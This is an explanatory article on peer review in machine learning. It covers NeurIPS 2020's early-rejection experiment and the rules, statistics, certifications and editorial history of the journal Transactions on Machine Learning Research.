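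An author can do very little with a note like that. Suvrit Sra of MIT said desperate students had come to him asking what to do next. Aurelien Lucchi of ETH Zurich, another area chair, proposed making the written explanation compulsory and allowing more words for it. In its instructions, NeurIPS had asked area chairs for only "a light motivation" to share with authors, and a fuller one would have taken some of the time the chairs were trying to save.

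Early rejection removed about 11% of papers. Withdrawals and rule violations had already reduced the 9,467 submissions to 9,283, so this was about 1,020 papers. (Subtracting the 8,186 papers that went to reviewers from 9,283 gives 1,097, so the percentage may be rounded down or a few more authors may have withdrawn.) The 2020 organisers also ran an experiment to find out how many of these papers would have been accepted after a full review. NeurIPS reported the following year that roughly 6% would have been, or about 60 papers.

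Losing 60 papers is a real loss to the people who wrote them, but it is only about 6% of the thousand papers rejected early. Reviewers and area chairs accepted about 23% of the papers that got a full review, so the area chairs were clearly picking out weak ones for early rejection. Ordinary rejections are less reliable. In the 2014 experiment with two committees, one committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other had rejected after a full review. Early rejection looks better partly because area chairs chose only the papers they felt surest about. But the 60 lost papers amount to about 3% of the roughly 1,900 that NeurIPS accepted, while a second set of committees would probably have replaced around half of that list. The complaint about missing explanations is stronger than any complaint about accuracy, because it applies to all thousand papers.

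The 2021 chairs dropped early rejection anyway, citing the 6% figure and the time area chairs had spent on the process. The time is probably the better reason, since each area chair had to look through about 20 papers to remove two, and most of those 20 still needed a full review. The 2021 chairs decided this while preparing for up to 12,000 submissions, although only 9,122 arrived. They kept the right to reject papers without review for breaking the page limit or other submission rules.

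## Transactions on Machine Learning Research: its rules and its record

After the changes that Hadsell and her colleagues made at NeurIPS in 2020, everyone still submitted at the same time, and reviewers could reject a sound paper for being unoriginal or unimportant. At *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the journal she founded with Kyunghyun Cho and Hugo Larochelle, authors can submit in almost any week of the year, and they don't have to persuade anyone that their work is original or very important.

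TMLR is an offshoot of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which is run by volunteers and free to read. JMLR began as a protest against the field's main journal. In 2001 most of that journal's editorial board resigned over its subscription fees and closed access, and joined JMLR. Schölkopf (2021) recounts this history in *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf* and reports that JMLR's submissions had grown from around 30 a month in 2013 to well above 100. JMLR's editors had begun turning it into an umbrella for several publications, which would include TMLR.

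JMLR accepts long papers, including expanded versions of conference papers. The founders of TMLR wanted the shorter papers that researchers usually send to conferences, and they ruled out any overlap with published work. On its home page, TMLR promises fast decisions, flexible timelines and room for topics that mainstream venues may not accept yet.

Conferences struggle to offer flexible timelines. In 2025, some NeurIPS authors asked why they could not respond when an area chair raised a new objection after the reviews. The program chairs replied that allowing this fairly would add weeks to the schedule and derail conference planning, according to NeurIPS. A journal with no meeting to plan can let the discussion continue.

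### From submission to decision

Authors upload an anonymous paper to OpenReview, a website that publishes papers along with their reviews, and suggest an action editor to handle it. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* give the editors-in-chief a week to assign an action editor. The action editor then has a week to check that the paper is suitable and another week to assign at least three reviewers. Reviewers get two weeks for a paper of up to 12 pages and four weeks for a longer one.

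A paper becomes public once the action editor approves it for review. Authors see each review as it arrives, but the other reviewers and the public must wait until all the reviews are in, which keeps the reviews independent. Reviewing is double-blind, although the action editor knows who the authors are. Anyone can volunteer to review a paper, and the action editor decides whether to accept.

Reviewers first submit their reviews without a score or recommendation. According to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this is meant to keep their minds open while they talk to the authors. The discussion lasts two to four weeks, during which authors can revise the paper as often as they like. Reviewers recommend a decision only after the discussion, and the action editor then has a week to make it. A short paper would take 70 days if everyone used all the time allowed.

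Papers rejected after review stay on OpenReview with their reviews. The authors can remain anonymous, and must do so if they want to submit a revised version to TMLR. The editors say openness leads to better and more constructive reviews, but they cite no evidence for this. Public reviews do let outsiders check a decision against the reasons for it.

### The two questions and the certifications

TMLR asks reviewers whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* treat the first question as more important. When the claims go further than the evidence, authors can run more experiments or narrow their claims. Suppose authors claim that a training method helps robots in general, but they tested it on only two models of robot arm. They could test more robots or claim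 only that the method helps those two arms.

The question about interest is deliberately easy to pass. A reviewer who is unsure should assume the answer is yes. The editors avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and a reviewer may not reject a paper because its method isn't new or doesn't beat a benchmark record. The editors' example of a paper that could fail is a class report that reruns a published experiment and finds nothing of general use. A systematic study of whether a published method works in other settings could pass.

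Novelty still matters if authors claim it, since a false claim to be first is a reason for rejection. The editors have made the second question stricter since 2022. Reviewers now consider whether the paper communicates its findings clearly to human readers, and the editors warn that a paper generated by AI with little human involvement is unlikely to pass, "at least with current AI systems".

TMLR recognises important papers through certifications, which are labels it gives to some accepted papers. A Featured Certification marks a paper that a top conference would probably have chosen for a talk. All the editors-in-chief jointly approve the Outstanding Certification, which is equivalent to a best paper award. Separate certifications go to surveys, studies that reproduce earlier work and, as an incentive to review well, papers by highly rated reviewers.

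### Is this a better way to judge papers?

The NeurIPS consistency experiments provide the best argument for TMLR's design. Committees agreed fairly well about which papers were weak, but poorly about which good ones were best. TMLR asks reviewers to identify weak papers and mostly leaves the ranking of good ones out of the acceptance decision. The experiments did not test the specific questions TMLR asks reviewers, so their support for its design is a reasonable inference.

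TMLR's rules also give authors a reason to tone down their claims, since doing so can get a paper accepted. At a conference that scores papers on impact, toning down a claim makes the paper look less important and may lead to its rejection. TMLR's reviewers also see the revised version of a paper they reviewed, whereas an author whose paper is rejected by a conference usually has to start again with new reviewers.

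The main argument against the design is that readers have far more papers than they can read and use acceptance at a selective venue to choose among them. Acceptance at TMLR usefully shows that three reviewers and an editor looked at the evidence, but it doesn't show which papers to read first. Hiring committees have the same problem. Authors therefore have a reason to submit the work they think is most impressive to conferences first and send TMLR the rest. If many do, the journal's reviewers get duller papers and have less reason to volunteer.

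The two questions don't remove taste from reviewing either. Reviewers can disagree about how much evidence is convincing, and a strict one can always ask for another experiment. Certifications bring back the judgement of importance, and the same reviewers and action editor help make it. But an author who is unlucky there loses only a label and keeps the publication, a much smaller loss than a rejection. TMLR's standard seems better than a conference's for deciding what belongs in the scientific literature. It is worse for deciding what deserves attention, and TMLR later turned to the conferences for help with that.

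### Hadsell's launch post

Hadsell wrote the announcement of 24 March 2022, though it carries all three founders' names. *TMLR is now accepting submissions* (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, 2022) opens with "Hugo, Kyunghyun, and myself" and closes with Hadsell's name, followed by "with" and the other two names. Hadsell uses "we" to report the founders' joint decisions.

TMLR had recruited over 150 action editors and over 1,500 reviewers, with strict quotas on how many papers each could receive. In the post, Hadsell calculated that they could handle 150 submissions a month. If more arrived, the journal would temporarily stop taking submissions rather than raise the quotas or let reviews take longer, "which we have decided is not acceptable".

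TMLR could have taken more papers if it had found more action editors, but extra reviewers would not have helped. At three reviews per paper, 150 papers a month need 5,400 reviews a year. Shared among 1,500 reviewers, that is 3.6 each, well below the default maximum of six in TMLR's reviewer guidelines. But if 150 action editors share those papers, each handles 12 a year, the full default quota in their guidelines.

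For reviewers, TMLR probably differs most from a conference in its timing. NeurIPS gave them a batch of papers at once in 2020, whereas TMLR aims to give each reviewer no more than one at a time.

Hadsell's plan to close TMLR to new papers when it is busy is an unusual way to handle growth. The NeurIPS 2020 chairs had dealt with too many submissions by rejecting some early and requiring every author to be available to review. Hadsell's plan would make authors wait before submitting, so that reviewers would not have to rush. The drawback is that authors could no longer submit at any time. The pauses TMLR has listed in its news were for the holidays, one from 2 December 2024 to 6 January 2025 and another on almost the same dates a year later.

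Hadsell also warned that the editors would watch for people who submitted a lot of papers and might limit them individually "to maintain fair access for all". This treats reviewers' time as a shared resource that a few productive groups could use up.

The post also described more experimental plans. Hadsell wanted workshops and small conferences to award their own certifications to TMLR papers, with guest editors choosing the papers. An internal committee would look into interactive papers in formats other than PDF, since an online journal with no printed proceedings "isn't bound to paper". Hadsell expected problems in the first few months and asked readers to "be kind to us".

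### A narrower rule on societal impact

TMLR's author guidelines require an impact statement only if the work "carries a significant risk of harm", whereas NeurIPS 2020 required one for every paper. The statement must describe possible good and bad effects on society and ways to reduce the harm.

TMLR adapted its ethics guidelines from the ones NeurIPS published in 2021 and kept their two parts, on harm to society and on research conduct. Reviewers can raise ethical concerns on the review form, and an action editor can require authors to add or improve a statement before publication. An action editor who thinks no statement would be enough, or who wants a reviewer with expertise in ethics, refers the case to the editors-in-chief. They can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but the guidelines reserve this for rare situations.

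This spares theorists from writing that their theorem has no foreseeable consequences. But authors are the first to judge whether their own work is risky, and most NeurIPS authors stopped discussing impact once they had the choice. The rule therefore depends heavily on reviewers noticing what authors leave out. The guidelines are also somewhat inconsistent. According to their closing lines, the editors expect submissions to discuss potential harms and will evaluate how deeply they do so, which sounds like a broader duty than the one in the instructions for authors.

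### How fast it is and how much it accepts

By its third year, TMLR had become a fairly large journal. The *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) counted 908 papers published that year and more than 1,735 since the launch.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 550 | 908 |
| Submissions per month (approximate) | 100 | 150 |
| Median days to decision, short papers | 91 | 97 |
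| Accepted, leaving out withdrawn and desk-rejected papers | 66% | 69% |
| Accepted, out of all submissions | 50% | 51% |
| Reviewers | 2,098 | 2,026 |
| Action editors | 202 | 418 |

The median wait of 97 days for short papers compares with 126 days at NeurIPS 2024. The difference is larger in practice because NeurIPS authors also have to wait for the deadline. If they finish a paper on a random day, they wait six months on average for a conference with one deadline a year, or two months if they can choose among three such conferences with evenly spaced deadlines. However, NeurIPS authors know the decision date in advance, whereas half of TMLR's authors with short papers waited longer than 97 days.

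TMLR does less well against its own target of about nine weeks, or 63 days. Cho and colleagues suggest that it might be having "growing pains" and report that action editors often complained that responsive reviewers were hard to find. If all 2,026 reviewers filled their quotas of six reviews each, they could handle about 4,000 papers a year, more than twice as many as arrived. Actual capacity is evidently lower, because some reviewers are slow or unavailable and others know little about the papers that need reviewing.

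The journal also ran low on action editors in mid-2024, although the 202 it had at the end of 2023 could in theory have handled about 200 papers a month. It more than doubled their number by inviting NeurIPS 2024 area chairs and senior area chairs who had published in TMLR. That was a sensible way to find qualified people, but it means the journal relies on many of the same volunteers as the conferences.

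The two acceptance rates imply that about a quarter of submissions were withdrawn or desk-rejected. Some authors presumably withdraw after bad reviews, so 69% overstates a paper's chances once review begins. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of its main-track submissions in 2025. TMLR doesn't require a paper to be important, so one would expect it to accept a larger share, and its higher rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless about evidence.

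Zachary Robertson of Stanford University independently measured TMLR's decision times in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (Robertson, 2026), using the public timestamps of 4,865 submissions that had at least three reviews and a decision. Action editors are supposed to decide within 35 days of the third review. The median decision took 45 days, 82.5% took longer than the limit, and a tenth took more than 72 days. The median was 41.5 days in 2022 and has stayed at about 45 or 46 since 2023.

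Robertson dates the data to 6 February 2025, which looks like a misprint because the post is dated 6 February 2026. About 72% of the 4,865 papers were successful. That is some 3,500 papers, twice as many as TMLR had published by December 2024.

TMLR's rules allow action editors extra time if the authors and reviewers are still talking, so a late decision doesn't necessarily break them. Robertson acknowledges this, but argues that an exception that covers most papers is no use to authors planning job applications or grants. The rejection rate was close to 28% however long authors waited, which he takes as a sign that the extra time is "pure process latency". That goes a little too far, because authors may spend the time running experiments that rescue a weak paper, and rejection rates for slow and fast papers could still be similar. His suggestion that TMLR publish typical waiting times is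 good either way, and would take the editors little work.

Most of the delay seems to come before the third review arrives, which fits the action editors' complaints. A short paper should take at most 70 days but typically takes 97, about 27 days over the limit. Robertson's median for the final stage is only ten days over that stage's limit. The comparison is rough because his data include long papers and other years.

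### The first Outstanding Certification

On 5 July 2023 TMLR announced that *A Generalist Agent* had won its first Outstanding Certification. The paper introduces Gato, a single neural network that can play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. TMLR (2022) lists Hadsell as one of the paper's 20 authors. The journal had given it a Featured Certification in November 2022. Kay, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2024) presented it as a poster at ICLR.

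Under TMLR's 2022 policies, when an editor-in-chief submits a paper, the other editors-in-chief choose an action editor who has no conflict of interest with any of them. The policies also describe the Outstanding Certification as an award for papers of exceptionally high quality and broad significance for the field.

### Conference posters, web papers and new editors

Publishing in a journal doesn't give researchers a place at a conference, where they could meet people who might use their work. ICLR partly addressed this by inviting Featured and Outstanding TMLR papers to be presented as posters at its 2024 meeting (ICLR, 2023). For 2025, ICLR planned to invite about 100 papers, and Cho and colleagues report that 75 were selected, including some that were neither Featured nor Outstanding.

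In August 2022, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML created a joint track for presenting journal papers, which they announced as an opportunity for JMLR authors (NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML, 2022). TMLR joined the track in October 2025 and introduced a Journal-to-Conference (J2C) Certification, which depends on whether the reviewers and action editor recommend the paper for the track. Papers with a Featured or Outstanding Certification also qualify.

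Authors choose one of the three conferences, and nobody reviews the paper again. *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*, by Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray, sets a limit of 150 papers for each conference in 2026. The papers do not appear in the conference's proceedings.

A*STAR, a Singaporean research agency with two J2C winners on its staff, says 10% of accepted TMLR papers get the certification. At the 2024 acceptance rate, that is about 5% of submissions. An author who mainly wants a NeurIPS poster would probably have better odds submitting to NeurIPS directly. The track is more useful to someone who chose TMLR for its reviewing and would also like a conference audience.

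On 25 November 2025, TMLR launched Beyond PDF, which lets authors submit a web page with interactive figures and videos. The journal's launch post had raised the idea of formats other than PDF three years and eight months earlier, and the change may have taken longer than Hadsell hoped.

By then Larochelle was the only founder still editing the journal. Cho had left at the end of 2024, and Nihar Shah, who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon University, replaced him. Larochelle's term ended on 1 January 2026, when Laurent Charlin of HEC Montréal joined the editors-in-chief. TMLR began with three editors-in-chief and now lists five.
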